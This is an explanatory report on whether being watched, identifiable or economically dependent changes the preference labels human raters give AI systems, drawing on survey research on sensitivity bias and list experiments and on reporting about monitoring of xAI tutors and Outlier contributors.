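# Does being observed or identifiable change the labels human raters give AI systems?

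## What is a human label, and why might being seen change it?

A human label is a person's recorded judgement of one item of data. Companies that build AI systems collect labels in large numbers to train and compare models. The people who give the labels are raters, also called annotators, labellers or tutors. Many of them are paid, and the people who pay them may be able to see who gave which label. Survey researchers have asked for decades whether people answer differently when somebody can watch, name or penalise them. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by randomly choosing which raters to watch or name and then comparing their judgements of a language model's answers. The available evidence comes from surveys, elections, performance ratings and other kinds of labelling work, and some of it applies to raters better than the rest.

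A preference label is the mark a rater makes on a scale to record which of two responses they prefer and how strongly. The scale commonly has five points, running from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. For example, a rater might see a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, followed by two responses. One begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The other begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and ignores the rule. These texts come from Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, which uses them to illustrate pairs that a program can build without a human judge, but a person shown the same pair would have an ordinary rating task.

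A preference label records that a rater chose one response over another, but the chosen response may not be good or even correct. The label often omits how strong the preference was. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, then reduced each answer to a win or loss for training. So when two responses are close, a very small influence on the rater could reverse the label.

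Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion. Second, if several raters judged the same output, the designers combine their judgements, for instance by majority. Third, the designers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts scores for new outputs from the labels on old ones. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted scores. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data. Similar comparisons are also used to evaluate models. On the public site Arena, visitors read answers from two models and pick one or declare a tie, and the site ranks the models by these votes.

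Professional workforces produce the preference data for the best-known language models, often through specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about half a million dollars and runs for six weeks, with a batch of labels each week. Lambert considers it an open question how workplace context shapes the labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a preference label as a "situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. They write about stress and strain, not observation, and they propose a hypothesis and a way to test it but report no measurements. Still, part of their reasoning applies to any working condition that raters share. Random errors average out over many labels, but if a shared condition pushes all the raters the same way, collecting more labels only gives a more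 precise estimate of the wrong value.

### Observed, identifiable, dependent

"Being seen" can refer to three different conditions. A rater is observed if they believe someone sees the work being done, live or in records. A rater is identifiable if they believe someone can connect a label with the person who gave it. A rater depends on the viewer if that viewer can affect their pay, their access to work or something else they care about. These conditions probably tend to occur together in paid rating jobs, which makes them easy to confuse, but any one of them can occur alone.

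Raters can be observed without being identifiable or dependent on the observer, as when a university records the screens of volunteers who log in with a random code and never give their names. A person who presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer while logged in to a personal account is identifiable, but they don't feel observed if they assume that no one will ever look, and they don't rely on the company for wages. Dependence alone is less familiar. It would occur if a vendor removed all worker codes and gave the client only the totals for a batch, and the client would cancel the contract if the totals disappointed. Each rater's job would then depend on the client's reaction, though the client could neither watch the work nor trace any label to a rater.

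In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) asked 77 students to write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, and then to grade it themselves. About half put their first names on the pages and expected to defend their grades to a graduate student, who had no power over them. The rest used a number they chose themselves and were told that their grades would go to researchers at another university. On a scale from 1 to 9, students who expected to defend their grades gave themselves 6.31 on average, against 6.82 for the others. After further experiments, Sedikides and colleagues attributed the lower grades to identifiability: students who knew that someone could link them to their grades expected to be evaluated, and focused on the weaknesses in their essays.

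The difference is small and only just statistically significant, and grading one's own essay is quite different from grading a chatbot. Still, it suggests that a name can change a judgement when only another person's opinion is at stake. Depending on the audience may have a different effect. Sedikides and colleagues report from earlier research that people move their views towards an audience's mainly when the audience controls what happens to them.

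Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) that it is "not a single independent variable", because it matters who answers to whom, for what, and under what rules. If an experiment made raters "accountable" and their labels changed, the result would therefore not show which part of the arrangement caused the change.

### Four conditions for a sensitive answer

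Survey researchers have the most developed account of why people misreport. They speak of sensitivity bias, the gap between true and reported answers that arises because a question is sensitive. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that it occurs for a given person if and only if four elements are present:

1. The person has a social referent in mind, meaning someone whose reaction matters to the answer. It can be an interviewer, a neighbour, an employer, the state, or the person's own self.
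2. The person believes that the referent can infer the answer, exactly or roughly.
3. The person believes that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers silence.
4. The person expects that failing to give the preferred answer will cost something, to themselves or to others. The cost can be embarrassment, money or physical harm.

Observation and identifiability affect whether the referent can learn the rater's answer. Dependence affects how much an unwelcome answer could hurt the rater, although embarrassment can also hurt a rater who doesn't depend on the referent. None of the three accounts for what the rater believes the referent prefers, since a rater can be watched constantly without having any idea what the watcher thinks. The better-known term "social desirability bias" covers only the part of sensitivity bias that comes from wanting to look good. A worker who fears an employer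 may care much more about giving a safe answer than about looking good.

Blair and colleagues define the bias as $\delta = \pi - \pi^*$, where $\pi^*$ is the share of people who truly hold a view and $\pi$ is the share who report it. If 60 per cent of raters truly prefer response A but 52 per cent say so, $\delta$ is −8 percentage points. If nobody misreports in the other direction, about 13 per cent of the people who prefer A (8 out of every 60) have hidden that preference. Blair and colleagues find that the bias in surveys is typically smaller than ten points.

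A rater might compare two answers to the question of who won the 2020 US presidential election, one that names Joe Biden and one that politely declines to discuss politics. The rater may have several referents in mind, such as a reviewer at the vendor, the AI company that hired the vendor, and perhaps colleagues in a shared chat channel. If the label carries an account number, any of them with access could learn which answer the rater chose. The rater has to guess what they prefer. One rater may suppose that the company wants caution, while another has inferred a reviewer's politics from comments on earlier work. The consequence of displeasing them may be a rejected batch or only an awkward message. With all four elements in place, the rater has a reason to misreport, but the direction depends on the guess, and if raters guess differently, their misreports will partly cancel out. If the rater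 becomes convinced that no one can trace the label, the theory predicts no bias from concern about the reviewer. But the rater is also a referent, and someone who would be ashamed of an opinion can hide it from themselves even when the label is anonymous.

Suppose the same rater compares two answers to 17 times 24, one giving 408 and the other 398. All four elements are technically present again: the reviewer exists, can see the label, wants 408, and may reject the work of anyone who picks 398. But a rater who has done the multiplication also thinks the answer is 408, so they have no different view to hide. Pressure can change a label only if the rater disagrees with the reviewer or would otherwise have guessed.

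Social pressure can change answers to factual questions too. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) describes Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which six confederates of the experimenter gave wrong answers aloud about the length of a line before the real participant spoke. On average, 35 per cent of participants followed them, even when the answer was obviously wrong. A rater at a screen will rarely hear six wrong answers first, but an official answer key with a mistake in it is a closer equivalent. A rater who spots the mistake and needs the work has a good reason to repeat it.

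### Care and content

Being seen can change a label in two ways. The first is a change in care. The rater may work more or less attentively, for example by doing the multiplication instead of guessing, or by checking every line of the poem for a g. The second is a change in content, where the rater may report a judgement other than the one they hold. Blair and colleagues make a similar distinction in surveys. A respondent who wrongly reports having voted because they made too little effort to remember has made an error, but the sensitivity of the question did not cause it.

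Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, produced something like both changes in one experiment. They asked 325 participants about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Some participants answered in confidence. Others expected to justify their answers to another participant in a taped discussion, and they either knew nothing about this person's politics or learned that the person was consistently liberal or conservative. Half of the groups wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half afterwards.

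Among people who wrote down their thoughts first, those who answered in confidence averaged 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more liberal. Those who expected a liberal partner averaged 5.49, and those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37. When the partner's views were unknown, opinions hardly moved (4.68), but people's thinking was more complex. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity, which is roughly how many separate considerations a person weighs and how far they connect them, and the average rose from 1.56 in confidence to 2.05 with the unknown partner. Expecting a partner with known views changed the opinions people gave, even though they faced nothing worse than an uncomfortable conversation. People therefore don't have to depend on an audience for it to change what they say, though dependence may add to the effect.

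When people marked their opinions before writing down their thoughts, their opinions no longer shifted significantly. Having to face an unknown partner made their thoughts simpler (1.39, against 1.64 when responses were confidential), apparently because they spent the time collecting reasons why they were right. It is hard to say which order a rater's job resembles. Someone who clicks within seconds has hardly formed any thoughts that being observed could change. A rater who must write a rationale before choosing looks more like the participants whose opinions shifted, while one who writes it afterwards may mostly be defending the choice.

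The experiment also makes it harder to separate care from content. The shift in opinion shrank but did not disappear when Tetlock and colleagues accounted for the thoughts that participants had written down in private. They infer that participants had tried to see the issues as their partner would. Some participants had probably changed their own minds before they reached the scale, and so were not misreporting their opinions.

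Two studies closer to the workplace show that accountable people can lean toward a view they know others hold. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In a Virginia Tech thesis, *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half of them heard beforehand that a supervisor had judged the interviewer badly. Those who were accountable and had heard this gave harsher ratings, which were also less accurate on one measure.

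The same arrangement can therefore help and harm labelling at once. A reviewer who checks a sample of each rater's work gives the rater a reason to read both responses to the end. This could reduce "prefix bias", the undue weight given to a response's opening words, which Lambert lists among the known faults of preference data. In earlier experiments that Tetlock and colleagues summarise, accountability weakened a similar habit of judging people on first impressions. But on the election question, raters may also guess the reviewer's opinions and label to match them. A buyer of labels would struggle to tell these effects apart, because agreement between raters rises both when everyone reads carefully and when everyone makes the same guess about what the reviewer wants. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly note, in discussing stress, that quality checks based on agreement do not remove a bias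 that raters share.

### Distorted from what?

Saying that being observed distorts a label assumes that an undistorted label exists. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires each person to have a single true answer. It does not cover people who have no view but answer anyway.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contain many such answers. Some labels express a real and fairly stable preference, some express one the rater put together on the spot from whatever seemed relevant, and some express no preference at all. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better, as with the goldfish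 poems, but are more doubtful about judgements of political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support.

Employers are also likely to have views on those subjects, and raters are likely to guess at them. A rater with no settled opinion on whether a chatbot should discuss the election may base the label on what they think the reviewer believes. Labels given in private would then differ from labels given under review, but it would be wrong to call the private label the honest one, because the rater had no settled opinion for the review to distort.

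It also matters what the designers wanted from the rater in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

In extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and designers who disagree with a label can overrule it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

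Raters who give evidence know or notice something the designers should take into account, either a fact or a community's standards. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement.

Authority is the most demanding role, in which a label counts because of who gave it. A representative group of raters acts as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the designers treat as binding. Coyne thinks a lone rater lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative sample of the population and probably the designers' consent.

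The table below gives Coyne's example tasks for each role. The last column adds what would follow if a rater leaned towards the employer's view.

| Role | Example of a task | What the label should match | Leaning towards the employer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers' judgement | Is the job |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | The fact | Does harm whenever the employer is wrong |
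| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | What the community thinks | Is a fault |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 election, or refuse? | The rater's own decision as a member of the public | Is a fault, and defeats the purpose of asking |

A rater who sets aside their own taste and picks the tone the company likes is doing good work if the designers wanted an extension of their own judgement. Even then, the rater may be trying to satisfy the wrong person, because the reviewer who can reject the work may belong to a vendor and may reward something other than what the designers had in mind. On the election question, Coyne argues for binding input from the public, and a rater who defers to the company hands the decision back to it. For the same reason, Coyne calls it flatly inconsistent to treat raters both as authorities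 and as extensions of the designers' judgement. Designers who select raters for agreement, and overrule them when they deviate, remove the independence that gave the raters their authority.

Raters often can't tell which role they occupy. The instructions for InstructGPT asked them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own sense of the words. A rater working in private would probably use their own interpretation, but one who expects somebody to check the label has a reason to guess what that person would pick, and under such instructions it is hard to call the guess a mistake.

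## How closely are the people who rate AI systems watched?

Some raters have more reason to expect a check than others, depending on where they work. Paid raters normally work through an account, which ties each label to a person. Many companies also record details of raters' work, such as which websites they visit, what is on their screens and how long each task takes. Journalists, unions and privacy campaigners have documented much of this since 2025, along with the penalties that raters face. Their work is good evidence of surveillance and pressure, but it doesn't show that either has changed a label, because none of them compared the labels of monitored and unmonitored raters.

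Some of these practices predate chatbots. The Platformer newsletter article *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that automated systems closely monitored Facebook's content moderators, who could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week. According to the article, data labellers and model raters for Meta and other companies work under similar surveillance and have similarly little job security.

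### xAI's tutors

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, employs raters it calls tutors to train its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 it ordered them to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks what people do on their computers, and gave them until 11 July. The order covered personal computers as well as company ones. Hubstaff can record websites, applications, keystrokes and mouse movements and take screenshots at intervals, as Storyboard18 noted in *Elon Musk's xAI sparks employee backlash over mandatory surveillance software*, drawing on a report by Business Insider. According to the news site dev.ua, xAI promised to use less than that: it would log only web addresses and applications, and only during working hours. It planned to use the log to evaluate performance and to study how tutors do their research.

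Tutors objected. One wrote on the company's internal Slack that he would resign over "surveillance disguised as productivity", and dozens of colleagues responded, apparently in support. xAI suggested that worried tutors set up a separate login or buy a new computer with their $50 monthly technology allowance. It later told employees that they could wait, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*. *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy* (Stephens, 2025) had reported the change by 15 July. The change applied to personal devices, so tutors with a company computer may not have benefited.

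xAI already has the tutor's label, and a log of web addresses adds some information about how the tutor reached it. When a tutor compares two answers about who won the 2020 election, the log would show whether they looked anything up, and whether they visited an election office's website or a partisan one. A tutor who knows this has a reason to check facts more carefully, and perhaps also to avoid sources the employer dislikes.

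xAI had already told tutors what it wanted on political subjects. In February 2025 Business Insider described an internal training document and interviews with seven current and former employees. Five workers said that new tutors had to review the document. It told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and listed ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not follow popular narratives uncritically". It also contained sample answers from Grok with the company's verdict on each.

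One sample question was whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok had answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its consequences may differ for marginalised groups. xAI rated this answer a violation of its principles, saying the word "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". An answer about the US border crisis failed because it left out the government's critics. The ratings did not all favour one political side. Grok earned top marks for an answer that called the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Black, antiquated and a justification for segregation.

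Four of the workers felt that the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. Another, who had worked in the industry before, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider little is known about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta handle political subjects in training, but he would be surprised if they gave raters such explicit instructions. xAI may therefore be unusual.

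The instructions make the employer's preference very clear. In Coyne's terms, xAI was asking for an extension of its own judgement. But the instructions also make it harder to tell what monitoring would add. A tutor who marks down the "however" answer is following a written rule, and might follow it just as closely in private. Monitoring would change the label only if the tutor disagreed with the rule and would have ignored it unobserved.

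Hiring could have a similar effect on the labels. One worker thought that xAI's training process was designed to filter out tutors with left-leaning views. If so, the labels would shift to the right because of who the tutors were, even if none of them hid an opinion. Tutors were using the document in early 2025, but the reporting doesn't establish whether they still were when Hubstaff was introduced that July.

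### Outlier's contributors

Freelancers on the platform Outlier are paid by the task to write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output. Outlier's owner, Scale AI, sells the results to AI companies. Meta is a customer and has owned 49 per cent of Scale since June 2025.

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to noyb's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 workers. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that each complaint concerns one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the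 lead.

The complaints allege that Outlier's website runs advertising and analytics trackers while people work, and that Scale makes workers take repeated identity checks, including facial checks, through a company called Persona. They also allege that Scale did not answer workers' requests for their own data.

EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that one of these firms, Fullstory, logged cursor activity and keyboard input, with network requests every few seconds. Reuters reported that the filings mention as many as 19 trackers, and that someone could use the activity records to reconstruct and replay a work session.

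Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its data practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. As of early November no regulator had ruled on the complaints, and noyb gave no date for a decision in its announcement.

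The trackers could influence contributors' labels only if contributors knew about them. noyb argues that the tracking goes against what workers could reasonably expect, while Scale maintains that it told them. If noyb is right, many contributors probably worked without feeling watched in this way. An effect on labels is more plausible if Scale is right, but even then a rater is unlikely to pick one response over another to please LinkedIn. The reviewer who can see the same session is much more likely to influence that choice.

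Scale's own published rules are better evidence of what contributors know. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises Scale's notice, dated 19 August 2026, about a screen-monitoring tool that some projects require. The tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs, notifications and personal content. Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. According to the notice, the tool can't record from the webcam or microphone, and it captures keystrokes only if they are visible on the screen. Scale may suspend an account or withhold payment when automated checks flag something, and in severe cases it may do so over a single image.

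Scale told Reuters that contributors opt into this tool and switch it on themselves. Those who refuse can stay on Outlier but can't do paid work on the projects that require it. In its notice, Scale cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis for the monitoring. This ground under the GDPR requires weighing a company's needs against the rights of the people concerned.

Even with identity checks, the name on an account may not be the rater's. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, with an Outlier account among those for sale. When someone works through a bought account, Scale can watch the screen and tie each label to the account, but the account is in somebody else's name. That worker may worry much more about the next face scan than about a reviewer's opinion of their labels.

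### Time, pay and access to work

Raters can fear losing work even if no camera records them. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), an Italian article on Outlier, draws on 35 interviews by DiPLab, a research group on platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that carries out technical investigations for workers. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and the first to click on a task gets it. Workers aren't paid for the time they spend waiting. Interviewees usually had about twenty minutes for a task, and their pay fell by half if they went over. A former contributor, whom the article calls Clara, said she finished each task as fast as she could because others would otherwise take the next one.

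An automated system assigns the work using data on performance and behaviour, so a contributor who suddenly finds no tasks may have trouble telling whether demand has dropped or the system has marked them down. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, workers in the UK, the US and Australia similarly described constant monitoring and unstable, piecemeal work.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent of respondents said they were paid for that time. Eighty-seven per cent said they regularly got tasks they had not been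 adequately trained for. Among workers whose employers set an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems workers face.

AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity campaigns for workers' interests in the technology industry. Both want policymakers to act on the survey's findings. The percentages may not hold for data workers in general, because the survey had only 160 respondents, its sponsors campaign on these issues, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. However, the reports of short deadlines match what DiPLab's interviewees in Europe said about a different workforce.

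Monitoring raters' speed can make them less careful. If a company times each task and cuts the pay of slow workers, raters have a reason to hurry. With the goldfish poem, checking the first letter of every sentence takes longer than picking the answer that sounds better. A reviewer who samples finished work gives raters a reason to be careful. The net effect depends on which check the rater fears more, which probably varies from project to project.

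Most of the documented penalties concern speed, identity or suspicious on-screen activity. Much less is public about what happens to a rater whose preference label differs from the one a reviewer would have given. When hiring raters, InstructGPT's developers tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them too rarely. For raters already at work, these sources establish only that performance data can affect how much work they get.

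Confidentiality agreements are part of the reason so little is known. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be able to organise without fear of violating these agreements, and xAI's staff spoke to Business Insider only on condition of anonymity, to avoid reprisals at work. Both facts suggest that raters worry about what their employers might do if they talk to outsiders, but they don't show that raters distort their labels. The xAI tutor who threatened to resign did so in writing, on a channel the company could presumably read, so even closely watched raters sometimes voice unwelcome opinions.

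### The four conditions in each setting

Visitors who vote on Arena without signing in aren't paid or assigned tasks, and they can leave whenever they like. The site receives their votes and, like any website, could log their IP addresses, but it has no names or payroll records to link to them.

The table applies Blair and colleagues' four conditions for sensitivity bias in surveys to these visitors and to the two groups of paid raters. "Documented" means company documents or reporting support the entry. "Guess" means the entry is only a reasonable inference.

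| Condition | xAI tutors | Outlier contributors | Arena visitors without an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody's reaction matters to the rater | Documented: xAI evaluates their performance | Documented: Scale controls their access to paid tasks | Guess: perhaps only their own |
| That person can learn the label | Guess, but close to certain: tutors are employees | Guess, but very likely: Scale pays by the task and verifies accounts | Guess: the site sees the vote but has no name for it |
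| The rater thinks that person prefers a certain answer | Documented for some political subjects in early 2025 | Guess: it probably varies by client and project | Guess: probably not |
| The rater expects an unwelcome answer to cost something | Guess: no report describes a penalty for a political label | Guess for labels; documented for slow work and flagged screen images | Guess: very little, since no pay is at stake |

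Neither group of paid raters has been shown to meet all four conditions. xAI told its tutors which political answers it preferred, but no report describes a tutor losing pay or work for choosing a different one. Scale can suspend contributors and withhold their pay, but there is hardly any evidence of what contributors think reviewers want to hear. All four conditions may well hold for both groups on some questions, but finding out would require asking the raters what they expect.

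Comparing Arena votes with paid labels wouldn't isolate the effect of surveillance, because Arena visitors also write their own prompts, follow no guidelines and have no deadline.

xAI is in a better position to find out. Some of its tutors could put off installing Hubstaff in July 2025 and others perhaps could not, so the company could check whether the two groups' labels on political prompts drifted apart afterwards. The groups may have differed from the start, since tutors with company computers may do other work, but labels from before July would help to correct for that. xAI has not published any such comparison.

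## How much do survey answers change when others can learn them?

Survey researchers have often put the same question to similar people in a more private and a less private way, then measured how far the answers differ. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison for its raters. The survey questions concern drugs, voting, prejudice and presidents, so the results apply to raters only by analogy. But there are hundreds of these experiments, and together they give a rough idea of how large the effect usually is and what makes it larger.

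### Taking away the interviewer

One way to make a survey more private is to remove the interviewer. Researchers randomly assign some people to an interviewer and others to a form or website that they fill in alone. If the groups answer differently, the likely reason is that one group had to tell another person their answers.

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed this research and concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether people have anything embarrassing to report and how the researchers designed the survey. According to *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions*, a guide from the survey software company Qualtrics, part of the review compared seven experiments on illegal drug use and found that people typically reported more drug use when they answered alone.

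Some people may boast, so more admissions don't prove more honesty. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates about good and bad aspects of their academic careers and checked the answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a phone interviewer, an automated phone system, or a website. Graduates who used the website reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated phone system fell in between.

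The researchers could link answers to records in all three groups, so none of the graduates was anonymous to them. The groups differed in whether another person was listening. Most raters work alone at a screen, which makes them more like the web group, so they are probably already as candid as having no live listener would make them. The experiment didn't vary whether someone would read the answers later, as a reviewer might read a rater's labels.

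The opinions people report can also change when an interviewer hears them. ICMA's *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect* reports a Pew Research Center comparison in which satisfaction with family life was 18 percentage points higher by phone than on the web. Phone respondents were also 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. No record shows which answers were true, but the gaps are large given that the interviewer was a stranger with no power over the respondents.

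Other researchers have tried adding an observer to an online survey, which is closer to a rater's situation. *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys* describes experiments in the United States and Denmark in which researchers tried to make respondents feel observed from the start. Some treatments did not make respondents feel observed. Others did, but respondents still did not change their answers to the questions where the researchers most expected a change.

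This is some of the best evidence that monitoring alone may have little effect on what people say online. It applies less to raters who depend on whoever is watching. A survey respondent who feels observed may reasonably expect no harm from it, in which case the last of Blair and colleagues' four conditions, that the respondent expects some harm, is not met.

Some online respondents may also have felt traceable before the experiment began. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 finding that the seemingly anonymous worker codes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, could reveal workers' identities. It also cites an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify 87 per cent of Americans. One more reminder of being watched may have little effect on people who already doubt a promise of anonymity.

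### How a list experiment works

An interviewer's absence doesn't help a person who fears that someone will read the answers afterwards. The list experiment deals with this by making sure that the record never contains the sensitive answer. Researchers carry it out in four steps:

1. They write a short list of harmless statements.
2. They divide respondents at random. A control group gets the harmless list, and a treatment group gets the same list with one sensitive statement added.
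3. Each person says how many of the statements are true of them, but never which ones.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's average.

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both, so any excess in the treatment group's average must come from the sensitive statement. If that group's average is 0.2 higher, the sensitive statement is true of about 20 per cent of people, though nobody can tell which people.

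Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, which the political scientist Eric Kramon analysed. The four harmless statements were that politicians had put up posters nearby, and that the respondent had read a newspaper almost daily to follow the campaign, met a politician to discuss his or her candidacy, and discussed the campaign with a chief or another traditional leader. One treatment group also heard "You received money from a party or politician." Another heard that they had voted for a party or politician because of such money. The table shows how many people gave each answer.

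| Number of true statements | Harmless list only | With "influenced by money" | With "received money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 215 | 235 |
| 2 | 235 | 204 | 280 |
| 3 | 72 | 113 | 96 |
| 4 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| 5 | not possible | 8 | 12 |
| **Average** | **1.73** | **1.96** | **1.93** |

Subtracting 1.73 from 1.96 gives 0.23, so the list estimate is that money influenced the votes of about 23 per cent of Kenyans. When interviewers asked directly, only 7.6 per cent said it had. If the estimate is right, about two-thirds of the people whose votes were influenced by money denied it.

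The share of people who merely received money was 20 per cent by the list and 23 per cent by the direct question, so people don't seem to have hidden it. Kenyans were apparently willing to say that a politician had paid them, but not that the payment had worked. Embarrassment seems a more likely explanation than fear of the law, since both answers imply an illegal deal.

The Kenyan figures also show weaknesses of the method. By the list estimates, more people were influenced by money (23.5 per cent before rounding) than received any (20.4 per cent), which is impossible. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so chance can easily explain the contradiction. The 20 people who answered "five" also lost their privacy, since that answer is only possible if the sensitive statement is true.

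### What hundreds of lists add up to

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment up to the end of 2017 and found 487 in 154 papers. They kept the 264 experiments, from 92 papers, that also had a direct question and a clear prediction about which way people would misreport. For each, they subtracted the list estimate from the direct estimate, so a negative result means that people admit to less when asked directly, and a positive result means that they claim more.

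To combine the experiments, they treated the true bias in each as a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The mean is the average bias for a topic, and $\tau$ measures how much the true bias varies between settings. Together, $\mu$ and $\tau$ give a predictive interval, the range where the true bias in a new study of the same topic would probably fall. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

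| Topic | Expected misreporting | Experiments | Average bias | 95% predictive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too few admit it | 19 | −8 | −25 to +8 |
| Voting in an election | Too many claim it | 10 | +7 | −12 to +26 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | 9 | +4 | −5 to +12 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | 12 | −1 | −12 to +9 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too few admit it | 16 | −1 | −22 to +20 |
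| Support for an authoritarian regime | Too many claim it | 21 | +14 | −14 to +42 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Too few admit it | 13 | −8 | −31 to +16 |
| All topics | Too few admit it | 196 | −4 | −26 to +19 |
| All topics | Too many claim it | 68 | +12 | −13 to +36 |

The averages are modest, and for prejudice they are close to zero, which surprised Blair and colleagues. But every predictive interval includes zero, and most also include a bias of 20 points or more in one direction, so knowing a survey's topic doesn't help much in predicting its bias. The +12 average for overclaiming depends heavily on which questions researchers studied, since about a third of those experiments concern support for authoritarian regimes.

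A small average can hide a great deal of lying. If nobody confesses falsely, the bias equals the share of people with something to hide, multiplied by the share of them who hide it:

$$|\delta| = \pi^* \times r$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the true share and $r$ is the rate of denial. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate $r$ from studies that check each person's answer against a record. In one study in Uganda, 85 per cent of business tax evaders denied evading tax. False confessions were rare across the studies of undesirable behaviour. If one business in ten evades tax and 85 per cent of the evaders deny it, the survey will understate evasion by only 8.5 percentage points, even though most evaders lied.

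This helps reconcile two reviews that seem to disagree. Blair and colleagues conclude that sensitivity bias is usually small or moderate, while Bursztyn and colleagues call it severe in many domains. The reviews partly count different things. They also cover different behaviour, since tax evasion, cheating and benefit fraud leave records, unlike opinions.

The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose that 10 per cent of raters disagree with their employer about how a chatbot should discuss the 2020 election, and almost all of them hide this in their labels. The average label moves by less than ten points and the majority label stays the same, but the minority's view nearly disappears from the data. That matters little if the developer only wants the majority's choice, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how divided people are.

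### The price of hiding an answer

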